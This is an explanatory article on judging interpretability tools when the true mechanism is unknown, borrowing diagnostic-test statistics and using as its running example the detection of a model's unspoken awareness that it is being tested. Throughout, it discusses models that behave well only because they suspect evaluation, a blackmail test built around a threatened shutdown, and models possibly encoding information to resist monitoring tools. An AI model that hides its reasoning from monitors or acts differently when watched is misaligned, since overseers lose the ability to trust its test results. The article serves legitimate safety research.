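# Evaluating interpretability methods when the true mechanism is unknown

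## What interpretability tools claim, and why the claims are hard to check

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. Most current work concerns large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding agents. Training adjusts the billions of numbers in such a network, called weights, which then stay fixed while people use the model. As the model processes a text, it passes each token (a word or part of a word) through a stack of layers, and every layer produces a long list of intermediate numbers, called activations. Developers design the training process but not the abilities that come out of it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanism behind those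 abilities, meaning the internal computation that produces a behaviour.

An interpretability tool turns a model's activations or weights into a statement about what the model represents or computes. AI developers have begun to cite such statements in safety reports for new models, sometimes as evidence about things that do not appear in the model's output. The statements can be false, and usually nobody knows the right answer to check them against. Medicine has the same problem when researchers need to know how often a new diagnostic test is wrong but no existing test detects the disease perfectly. Epidemiologists have methods for this, and a fair amount of experience with how those methods fail.

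### The main kinds of tool

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier. Researchers train it on activations from labelled examples, such as exam questions and ordinary requests, to predict the labels of new examples from their activations alone. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a very large learned dictionary. People or other models then name each entry based on the texts that activate it.

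In activation patching, researchers replace some of a model's activations during a run with those from another run, such as one on an altered prompt, and measure how much the output changes. Repeating this across many components yields a circuit, a map of the parts that together produce a behaviour. The logit lens applies the model's last step, which converts activations into scores for the next token, to a middle layer. This shows what the model would predict if it stopped there.

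Newer tools describe activations in plain English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a system that needs no question. One model describes an activation in words, a second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone, and training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

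That reward does not require the description to be true, and parts of it are often false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description included a specific chronicle that does not appear in the passage. Anyone can catch that error by reading the passage, but there is no text to check when the description is that the model suspects it is being tested.

### Why there is usually no gold standard

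Claims about a model's mechanism are hard to check because someone who has the weights can replay a run and inspect every multiplication in it, but still lack the correct description of what the multiplications compute together. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person would do such sums with simple carries. The network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect, even though the model was tiny and the mathematics of the task was well known.

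Observing a model's behaviour does not reveal its mechanism either. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two networks can produce the same outputs with different algorithms. A successful probe is also insufficient, because it may detect something that only correlates with the property of interest, or information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use.

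The textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* states flatly that interpretability has no ground truth in real-world data, only something resembling it in simulated data. This is slightly too strong, because an experiment can settle whether disabling a given component lowers the model's score on a given task. Claims about what an activation means, or what the model represented as true, are harder to check, and those are the claims people want for safety purposes.

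In diagnostic medicine, a reference standard is the benchmark researchers score a new test against, and it may have errors. A gold standard is a reference standard that makes no errors. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of how to assess tests when the gold standard is missing, stress that only a gold standard gives unbiased estimates of a new test's accuracy. Interpretability has many candidate reference standards but no gold standard for most interesting claims.

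### An example: did the model think it was under test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because a safety test is informative only if the model behaves in the test as it would in use. In one test by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and the testers watch whether it blackmails the engineer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues show a transcript in which Claude Opus 4.6 decides against blackmail and never mentions suspecting a test. Their tool's output for that transcript includes "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If the tool is right, the model's good conduct is weak evidence about how it would act with a real engineer. The tool should detect whether the model took this transcript to be a test. This yes-or-no fact is the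 target condition, and the hard cases are those in which the model suspected a test without writing it down.

If a model never mentions being evaluated, the transcript can't show whether it noticed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison from one of Anthropic's safety reports. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, asked two Claude models afterward whether they had been in an evaluation. Opus 4.5 detected evaluations 12.5% of the time, and its successor, Opus 4.6, 45.5% of the time. Yet the rate at which the models raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so someone who read only the transcripts would have concluded that awareness had dropped by about four fifths.

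The true figure may not be 45.5%. The model processes the whole conversation again when it answers a follow-up question, and it may then combine cues that it had not combined while it was working. The answer is also reliable only if the model is honest, which is an awkward assumption in a safety investigation.

The remaining option is to label prompts by origin, counting everything from a benchmark as a test and everything from real users as ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes in six models separated evaluation from deployment with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. (AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random evaluation item above a random deployment item; guessing gives 0.5.) In the same models, more than 93.9% of samples contained no stated awareness of being evaluated. The probe's score measures how well it recovers the setting,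 so the gap between these two findings need not indicate hidden awareness. The model may register that a text looks like an exam question without concluding that anyone is examining it. Donnelly and colleagues observe that labels by origin can also be wrong in both directions, because a model can treat a benchmark item as an ordinary request, and real users sometimes deliberately test the model.

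### Error rates, and what a flag is worth

Suppose a tool either flags or doesn't flag each transcript for a target condition. Its sensitivity is the share of transcripts with the condition that it flags, and its specificity is the share of transcripts without the condition that it leaves unflagged. The probability that a flag is right is the tool's positive predictive value, the share of flagged transcripts that have the condition. This depends on prevalence, the share of all transcripts that have the condition, as well as on sensitivity and specificity.

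Take some invented numbers as an illustration. A developer runs a tool over 10,000 transcripts. Prevalence is 1%, sensitivity 80% and specificity 95%.

| | Model took it for a test | Model did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Tool does not flag | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity and specificity come from the columns: 80 of 100, and 9,405 of 9,900. The predictive value comes from the top row, where 80 of 575 flags are right, or about 14%. In general,

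positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

False alarms far outnumber hits because there are 99 unaware transcripts for every aware one, and the tool wrongly flags 5% of the unaware ones. Perfect sensitivity would raise the predictive value only to 17%, while raising specificity from 95% to 99% would raise it to 45%. If half the transcripts in a test set had the condition, 94% of the tool's flags would be correct, even with its original error rates. A predictive value measured on a balanced test set therefore does not apply where the condition is rare.

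The tool's flag rate and overall accuracy are also misleading. It flags 5.75% of transcripts, almost six times the true prevalence. Its overall accuracy is just under 95%, but a tool that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

With real transcripts, the developer sees only the right-hand column of the table, which shows 575 flagged and 9,425 not flagged. To fill in the other two columns, the developer would need to know which transcripts have the condition.

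### How far the comparison with medicine goes

Medical researchers fill in those columns by giving the same patients both the new test and the reference standard. When some patients don't receive the gold standard, perhaps because it is invasive or expensive, researchers can use statistical methods that rely on the patients who do. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues reviewed 209 articles and counted 51 such methods. These methods can't be used for a model's unspoken awareness that it is being tested, because no natural transcript has a gold-standard verdict. The review found far fewer methods that work without a gold standard. Seven correct for a reference standard whose error rates are known, and four combine several imperfect references. Interpretability researchers can borrow these methods or study the agreement between tests.

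Even there the fit is imperfect, because a disease is usually one definite thing that a patient has or lacks whatever the tests show, while a model may have several correct descriptions at different levels of detail. A tool and its reference can therefore disagree without either being wrong, and a two-column table cannot record that. A model may also become aware of a test partway through an answer. For this reason, Donnelly and colleagues define test awareness step by step, as something that can become active at any token.

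Many tools also return text, which has to be converted into a yes or a no. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description at each, and passed the descriptions to an automated grader. A transcript counted as aware if the grader marked any of the 50 as a yes. The grader looks sound, with 97% agreement on 186 descriptions that two of the researchers graded by hand, but they call the any-of-50 rule arbitrary, and it can magnify small error rates. If, again as an illustration, the whole process produced a false yes for one description in a thousand, independently each time, about 5% of unaware transcripts would be flagged. An evaluation therefore tests the description, grader and rule together. With activation oracles, it also tests the wording of the question, since the same researchers found that simple rewordings moved their oracles' scores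 by up to ten percent in either direction. The results can also omit some answers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites earlier work in which about half of an oracle's free-text answers were too generic to check.

Interpretability researchers have one large advantage over physicians. Sharkey and colleagues note that AI systems allow more access and control than biology does. A researcher can run the same model on the same prompt a thousand times, or rewrite a chemistry exam question as a message from a chemist who wants help with a spectrum, and see whether the tool's result changes. They can also train a model to have the property that the tool should detect. Physicians can rarely give a patient the condition a test is meant to find, except in a few trials that deliberately infect consenting volunteers.

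The last difference, by contrast, makes evaluation harder. Copying a model's activations does not disturb the run, but almost everything else an evaluator does gives the model something new to react to, and in this example the evaluator is studying how the model reacts to being examined. The model may detect that transcripts written to check the tool are artificial. Barez and colleagues also raise the possibility that capable models will learn to encode information in ways that resist known tools, in which case error rates measured this year could be out of date next year.

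An evaluator can start by restating the tool's claim so that it could turn out to be false. The evaluator then tests the tool on negative controls, which are built so that it should find nothing, and on planted cases, where researchers have deliberately inserted the mechanism or behaviour. The next step is to check whether results on planted cases hold for natural ones. On natural cases, the evaluator has to score the tool against an imperfect reference, compare it with other tools, or fit a latent class model, which treats the truth as unobserved and estimates several tools' error rates from their pattern of agreement. All of these methods can fail when tools, or a tool and its reference, make the same mistakes on the same cases, so the evaluator needs to check separately for shared errors before using error rates to support a claim about safety.

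## Turning an interpretation into a question that can be right or wrong

An evaluator can't score the output "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me" as it stands, because it could mean that the model believed it was being tested, that the activations encode something artificial in the text, or that the model suspected the engineer in the story of setting a trap. Before looking at any results, the evaluator has to fix the target condition, the unit that each verdict applies to, the threshold for a positive result, and the level of the claim (how much it asserts about the model's computation). Otherwise, the evaluator can pick whichever reading the results favour.

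### The target condition, the unit and the threshold

"The model took this transcript to be a test" covers at least two conditions. Donnelly and colleagues had a language model read the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, and record separately whether the reasoning mentioned an intent to evaluate the model and whether it mentioned that the prompt looked like a test question. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, 34.5% of responses mentioned a test question and none mentioned an intent to evaluate. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, 0.5% mentioned a test question and 14.0% mentioned an intent to evaluate. Only the suspicion of being evaluated matters for the blackmail transcript, so a better target condition is that the model represented the situation as staged to examine its conduct.

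The wording used to build a tool also matters. A common way to build a probe is to subtract the average activations on prompts that announce ordinary use from the average on prompts that announce an evaluation. The difference is a direction, and the probe scores a new text by how far its activations lie along it. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six framings of each kind and crossed them to make 36 probes, with identical task text throughout. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5 model, the correlation between model size and probe accuracy was +0.94 for one probe and −0.82 for another that differed only in its framing of ordinary use. A researcher could have concluded that larger models are more aware of evaluation, or less, depending on the phrase chosen. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the score. That share depends on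 the framings Noël chose, but two earlier groups published correlations with opposite signs, and both fall within the range of the 36 probes. It is safer to write down the target condition first and then build the probe from many wordings of it.

The unit of analysis can be a token, a transcript or a whole model, and a result for one need not hold for another. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that further training on example responses improved the probe's accuracy in two Olmo models and also raised the rate at which they mentioned being evaluated, so the two measures agree at the level of whole models. But the rank correlation between them across individual prompts stayed below 0.19 in six models, roughly what random directions produced. A probe that ranks models sensibly could therefore still be useless for deciding which transcripts to distrust.

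The same researchers graded stated awareness from 0 to 3, where 1 meant weak or ambiguous and 2 meant explicit. For Olmo3-32B, 6.10% of responses are positive if the threshold is 1, and 0.13% if it is 2. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, so evaluators can use it to compare probes without choosing a threshold, but it doesn't classify individual transcripts. Evaluators should set the threshold using transcripts excluded from scoring, because tuning it on the test set makes the tool look better than it is.

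### Three levels of claim

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish between whether a network represents some information, whether it uses that information, and what role the information plays. The levels in the running example are as follows.

| Level | Claim | Evidence needed | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | The activations carry the information that this is a test | A probe recovers it in new transcripts where format and topic do not give the answer away | Whether anything later in the model uses it |
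| Used | The information affects whether the model blackmails the engineer | Changing it changes the blackmail rate, and random changes of the same size do not | What role it plays |
| Used in this way | The model expects scrutiny and holds back for that reason | Interventions for which rival accounts predict different results | Rivals that nobody has thought of |

Evidence of presence can be weaker than it looks, because benchmark prompts differ from real requests in format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models to sort transcripts into evaluation and deployment. Gemma-2-9B reached an AUROC of 0.676 on an ordinary set. On a second set, where both kinds of request appeared in both benchmark and casual formats, its AUROC fell to 0.508, near chance, so the model had mostly been sorting by format. A probe can also sort by format,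 so for the blackmail transcript it would have to separate staged office emails from real ones written in the same style.

A model also may not use information that is present in its activations. Nayan and colleagues found that probes could still read the information from the activations, with an AUROC above 0.98, on rewritten prompts that pushed the models' own answers below chance.

Researchers test whether a model uses information by intervening, for example by steering, which adds a direction to the activations while the model writes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that steering towards evaluation raised the average stated-awareness grade by up to about 0.7 points in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Nayan and colleagues found that steering changed results on three tasks while random directions did not. These experiments show that adding the direction can affect the output,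 but not that the direction does so in an ordinary run, and neither concerns a decision about blackmail. To test whether test-related information affects that decision in an ordinary run, an evaluator could rerun the scenario many times, replace the information with its value from a matched run that the model takes to be real, and count how often the model blackmails.

The result would still be an average over runs. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use causal inference's ladder of association, intervention and counterfactual, and they stress that evidence on one rung does not justify claims on the next. "The model held back in this transcript because it suspected a test" is a counterfactual claim about a single run. They regard such claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. A researcher can at least replay the run with one activation changed, but the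 result applies to that change in that run and may not carry over to other inputs.

At the third level, the evaluator needs a rival account, for example that the direction represents "this is fiction" and the model avoids blackmail because it is completing a story in which the assistant behaves well. Removing the direction could then change the blackmail rate just as it would if the model expected scrutiny. The two accounts predict different results in a scenario that is plainly fictional but gives the model no reason to expect grading. Blackmail should return there if the model was holding back because it expected scrutiny, but not if it was following a story.

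Hu and colleagues recommend deriving such predictions before the experiment, including which quantities should stay the same. They use zebra finches to show what can go wrong otherwise. Suddenly silencing one brain region stops a bird from singing because it also disrupts regions downstream, yet birds that lose the region permanently recover their song. A similar problem occurs in language models, where later components can partly compensate when researchers disable an earlier one.

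Donnelly and colleagues define unverbalized awareness as an internal state of recognition that does not cause the model to write about it. That definition leaves open whether the state affects anything else, so detecting it is not enough for the safety argument. To conclude that the model behaved well because it recognized the test, an evaluator also needs evidence that the recognition affected its behavior.

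### When several mechanisms fit all the data

Claims at the third level face a problem of identifiability, which more data of the same kind cannot solve. A quantity is identifiable if the data, under stated assumptions, can determine its value. The same problem arises for the error rates that latent class models estimate. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to explanations. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the standards researchers use to judge explanations.

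They tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 circuits that reproduced XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed the logic-gate interpretations of its neurons that were consistent with the activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

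They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that could implement them. To check a match, they swapped intermediate values between runs and compared the network's output with the algorithm's prediction. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and the circuit counts are lower bounds because the search skipped the denser circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates.

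These counts overstate the number of different theories, because Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even when they place the same algorithm in different neurons, and a network may well do the same thing in two places. But every candidate has a perfect score, so even if there were only two different algorithms among them, the score could not identify the true one. Preferring the simplest candidate did not single one out either.

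It is unclear how far this extends to language models. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, which suggests that increasing a network's size does not remove the problem. A language model performs many tasks with the same weights, which might reduce the number of valid circuits, but nobody can search one exhaustively to check.

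### Good scores and untested assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, summarize the problem as "validation is not identification". Researchers validate an explanation with a score, such as a faithfulness score for how well a circuit reproduces the model's output. They then describe the explanation as the cause of the behaviour, which follows only under assumptions that the score does not test. Lin and Liu give four common cases, paraphrased here.

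| Method | What researchers report | What the result does not test |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Patching changes the output | That the effect runs through a pathway the model normally uses, and that the circuit is complete |
| Steering with a sparse autoencoder | Activating a dictionary entry changes behaviour | That the dictionary contains the model's own units, and that they do not divide further |
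| Matching a network to an algorithm | Swapped values have the predicted effects | That the search found a real correspondence and did not create one |
| Probing with ablation | Deleting the probed information does or does not change behaviour | That the information sits in one place, and that the deletion removed all of it |

To see how often researchers state such assumptions, Lin and Liu audited ten interpretability papers with a single coder. None had a section on the assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a good score as causal support without stating the assumptions separately, and three more did so with caveats.

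In a second audit, two coders assessed 30 papers. Again no paper had a dedicated section, and either 19 or 26 substituted a score for an argument, depending on how one resolves the coders' disagreements. The coders disagreed often. Cohen's kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, 0.43 on whether it substituted a score for an argument, 0.56 on the type of causal claim it made, and 0.52 on whether it tested that claim.

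Lin and Liu admit that they hand-picked a small sample for the first audit, that neither audit measures how common the practice is, and that the exact counts depend on the coding rules. They also say that coders in the larger audit saw only abstracts and basic details such as titles. This last limit is serious because coders can't tell from an abstract whether the main text has a section on assumptions, so the zero out of 30 adds little to the zero out of ten. Lin and Liu interpret the low agreement on disclosure as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but a vague coding rule would also produce low agreement. The audits are therefore weak evidence about the field, though the logical point doesn't depend on them and has worked examples to support it.

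#### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output. Units A, B and C hold x, 0 and x respectively. The output is 2B + C, so x reaches it only through C. A is disconnected from the output, while B is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it were not always zero.

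We then run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5, but only along the direction halfway between A and B. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. A differs between the two runs, and patching along this direction adds part of that difference to B. Anyone who saw only the output would conclude that A and B carry the input.

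They found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. In the task, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a bottle of milk to someone, and the model should supply "Mary". They searched one component for a direction that tracks the order of the names, and patching along the best one removed 46.7% of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". Patching the entire component instead strengthened the preference by 8%. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, its effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the model's main information channel passed the same check, with its effect falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

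Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, deny that these are illusions. They point out that in the three-unit network, C, the unit that carries the signal, also fails the check. Removing the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output leaves only 20% of the effect. They add that the GPT-2 direction flipped the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of nearly half is substantial when several components contribute to the same task.

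Much of the dispute is resolved by specifying whether a claim is about the effect of patching or about what the model does in ordinary runs. Patching along this direction does move the output towards John. But the result for the whole component counts against the claim that the model uses this direction to track the order of the names in ordinary runs.

#### A dictionary that depends on its size

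In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes for the same layer of GPT-2 Small. Of the 1,536 entries in one dictionary, 657 (43%) had no close match in a dictionary half the size. (Lin and Liu give the share as about a third.) The cutoff for a close match is a judgement call, but dictionaries of equal size matched on 94% of entries, so retraining alone does not explain the unmatched entries. Adding them to the smaller dictionary cut its reconstruction error by almost 10%, so they held information the smaller dictionary had missed.

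Larger dictionaries don't converge on basic units either. When researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on the entries of a large dictionary, an entry for Einstein broke down into entries such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A statement like "the model has a feature for being tested" therefore depends partly on the chosen dictionary size.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

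An explanation may not need to be unique if it serves its purpose. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic position on which an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model, and Leask and colleagues likewise advise choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. There is a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions, so the choice between them makes no practical difference.

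This works as long as the rival explanations agree wherever people intend to rely on them. In the blackmail example, fear of scrutiny and following a story could both explain every test run but predict different behaviour towards a real engineer. To predict behaviour outside the test, people would then need to know which explanation is right.

Joshi and colleagues offer a more careful version, in which researchers state all the explanations that their evidence cannot separate. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. On this view, a claim is relative to the experiments available so far, and a new kind of intervention can separate explanations that earlier experiments could not.

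Another option is to check consistency rather than truth for now, since this needs no gold standard. Hu and colleagues suggest looking for what stays the same across conditions and methods. They cite work in which separately trained sparse autoencoders found different individual features, but the features occupied reproducible subspaces. Consistency is easier to check than truth, and inconsistency is informative because if two tools give opposite answers to the same well-defined question, one of them is wrong. Agreement is less informative, because both results may depend on the same misleading cue.

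### Which claims can be scored

The easiest claims to score are about the effect of a specified intervention or how well a probe recovers a known label, such as whether a prompt came from a benchmark. The claim "the model took this transcript to be a test" can be true or false once someone defines it, but scoring it requires planted cases or an imperfect reference standard. A claim about how the model uses information can be scored only by comparing it with named rival claims and testing predictions on which they differ. "This is the mechanism" and "this is the feature for being tested" cannot be scored until someone restates them as one of these kinds of claim.

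In the running example, a claim that can be scored might be that, at some token before its decision about blackmail, the model represented the scenario as staged to examine its own conduct. The tool's result for a transcript counts as positive if its score exceeds 0.8 at any such token, a threshold set using other transcripts. (All numbers here are invented.) This claim is about whether the information is present in the model. A separate claim, about whether the model uses it, might be that replacing the information with its value from a matched realistic run raises the blackmail rate by at least ten percentage points over 500 reruns, while random replacements of the same size do not. Either claim could be true while the other is false, so each needs its own test.

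## Testing the tool where there is nothing to find

A negative control is a case where the target condition is absent, so any flag the tool raises is a false alarm. The share of controls it leaves unflagged is a direct estimate of its specificity. This is usually the easiest test to run, because the evaluator doesn't have to find or create a case of hidden awareness. It also measures false alarms, which are the most damaging error when the condition is rare.

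Each control removes something and leaves the rest in place, so it can reveal only some false alarms.

| Control | What it removes | False alarm it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Network with random weights | Everything the model learned in training | The tool finds learned concepts where there are none |
| Random layers with the trained word vectors kept | What the layers learned | The tool credits the layers with information already in the words |
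| Shuffled labels | The link between texts and labels | A probe scores well by luck or through repeated tries |
| Shuffled or random inputs | The meaning of the text | The tool gives plausible output whatever the input |
| Untouched base model | The planted behaviour | An investigator reads a hidden behaviour into ambiguous output |
| Transcript matched in topic | The target condition, but not the subject matter | The tool reacts to the topic or wording |

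Shuffling the labels is a good way to check whether a result could be due to luck. Suppose a researcher trains a probe at each of 40 layers and reports the best one. With random labels, each probe should score about at chance on new transcripts, but the best of the 40 will probably score slightly above it. Repeating the whole search with reshuffled labels shows how high the best score can get by luck.

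### Networks with random weights

This control became well known through work on image classifiers. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues found that these maps can still look plausible after researchers randomise the classifier's weights. Randomising the weights erases what the classifier learned, so a map that barely changes afterwards is poor evidence about what it had learned.

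Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar test on sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models, which are transformers (the type of network behind current language models), with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared each trained model with three random versions. One was the model before training. For the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, keeping the trained word vectors in one version but not the other. They also fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word vector as a control.

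Heap and colleagues sampled 100 dictionary entries from each autoencoder. A language model described each entry from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to judge which marked tokens in other examples activated the entry. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models, and they cite earlier work on a one-layer model in which such scores distinguished the two.

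Part of the reason seems to be that simple entries are easy to describe. In the random networks, most entries responded to one or a few tokens. One responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and the language model described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. In the later layers of trained models, entries responded to a wider range of tokens, and some still had accurate descriptions. The average score didn't reflect this difference. The result therefore counts against using the average score as evidence of learned concepts, but it doesn't show that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models, and Heap and colleagues say so.

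### Comparing a result with random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making this comparison a routine statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis returns an explanation from a system known to lack the relevant mechanism.

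The researcher first runs the analysis on the trained network and records a score, such as a probe's accuracy. They then repeat the whole analysis on *B* random networks and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1).

If 2 of 100 random networks matched the trained one, for example, p would be 3/101, or about 0.03. Adding 1 to both counts keeps the test valid however many random networks are used, and 20 are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them match. Many versions of the test take little compute, since randomly rotating saved activations or shuffling labels doesn't require retraining the model.

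The paper tries this on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks each:

- **Sentiment.** Probes on every layer of BERT, an early language model, predicted whether a film review was positive far better than guessing. No layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks, although the gap grew in later layers.
- **Parts of speech.** Only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks.
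- **Location.** Probes on Pythia-160M predicted the coordinates of places from their names. Here the random networks kept the trained word vectors, and only the trained model's later layers clearly beat them.

A result can therefore be better than guessing even if it depends little on what the layers learned. The sentiment result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because failing to detect a difference doesn't show that there is none.

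### When the structure comes from the data

Structure found in a random network may not be a false alarm. Text has structure before any network processes it, and a random network still transforms its input in a consistent way. An entry that responds only to the word "papers" reflects something real about the text and the activations. Heap and colleagues raise this possibility and show mathematically that if data are sums of a few underlying signals, multiplying them by a random matrix preserves that structure.

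Small random networks produced outputs that were almost equally easy to describe with a few active entries, whether the input was structured data or pure noise. This suggests that the network itself, as well as the data, contributes some of the apparent structure. The experiment leaves open which effect matters more in language models.

Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that tools which break down activations layer by layer will probably find features that explain the statistical structure of the activations, rather than features the model's computations use. Finding a feature this way can support the claim that it is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

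Whether a result is a false alarm therefore depends on the claim. In the location task, the word vectors alone predicted about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and the output of the random layers still predicted about 38%. Recovering location from the random network correctly shows that the information is present. It would be a false alarm only if taken as evidence that the layers had computed the location. The relevant measure for that claim is how much the trained network improves on the random one.

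The same applies to probes for test awareness. A probe on a network with random weights might well separate exam questions from chat messages, because random layers preserve the difference in format. A similar score on the trained network would then be no evidence that the model had represented the blackmail scenario as staged.

### Randomising the tool

Researchers can also randomise part of the tool instead of the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions that kept some parts at or near their random starting values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for the accuracy of descriptions, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for recognising a concept from selected entries, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing one fact without disturbing others.

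The strongest of these versions still learned a good deal, because its dictionary directions could move up to about 37 degrees from their random starting points and its other parts trained freely. Fixing the directions completely lowered the share of variance that the autoencoder reconstructed from 0.85 to 0.58 and the fact-editing score from about 0.73 to about 0.6, so those two measures do reflect some learning. The test of recognising a concept from its single best entry was less informative, since a version with fixed random directions scored 0.70 in one setting, the same as the trained one. With 73,728 entries to choose from, some will track any given concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures rather than a judgement on sparse autoencoders.

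A control can also show that a score doesn't measure what is claimed. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines claims that a particular mapping translates one model's activations into another's. Linear CKA, a common similarity score, compares the two sets of activations without using the mapping, so scrambling the mapping leaves the score unchanged. A rule that accepted a mapping if either CKA or the mapping's accuracy on new data exceeded 0.5 wrongly accepted the mapping in 12 of 20 null tests. The researchers then changed activations in one model and checked whether the translated change had the same effect in the other. This test rejected every null mapping and accepted the genuine one in all four setups.

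### Controls for investigators and transcripts

Researchers can use random networks to test whether a finding depends on training, but not to measure the tool's specificity on transcripts from a working model. That measurement requires controls that resemble the cases people will examine.

When a person or an AI agent interprets the tool's output, the control should test the investigator as well as the tool. In an auditing exercise, an investigator looks for a hidden behaviour planted in a model. If every model has one, an investigator who always reports something will look good. The organisers can include copies of the original model with nothing planted in them, without revealing which they are. The share of these copies that the investigator calls clean is the specificity of the investigator and tool together. Ordinary training can also leave odd behaviours, so the organisers should define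 in advance what counts as a false alarm.

For the blackmail example, a useful control keeps the subject matter but gives the model no reason to suspect that it is being tested. The model might summarise a news article about AI safety tests, or edit a story in which an engineer suspects a colleague of setting a trap. A tool that flags these transcripts may be detecting the topic of tests or manipulation rather than the model's own suspicion. The evaluator should also include realistic office emails about an affair and a shutdown, in case the tool reacts to those details.

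It is hard to be sure that the condition is absent from a control. A random network can't suspect that it is being tested, but a working model might do so in any transcript that resembles a known evaluation. The most realistic controls are therefore the ones where we can be least sure the condition is absent. If some of them do contain it, correct flags will count as false alarms and the tool will look less specific than it is.

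### How much 60 controls can establish

Suppose, as an illustration, that an evaluator runs the tool on 60 control transcripts and it flags 3. The estimated specificity is 57/60, or 95%, but a sample this small leaves a wide range of possible values. An exact 95% confidence interval puts the upper limit for the false-alarm rate *f* where 3 or fewer false alarms would have a probability of only 2.5%:

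Σ C(60, k) × *f*^k × (1 − *f*)^(60 − k) = 0.025, summing over k = 0, 1, 2, 3.

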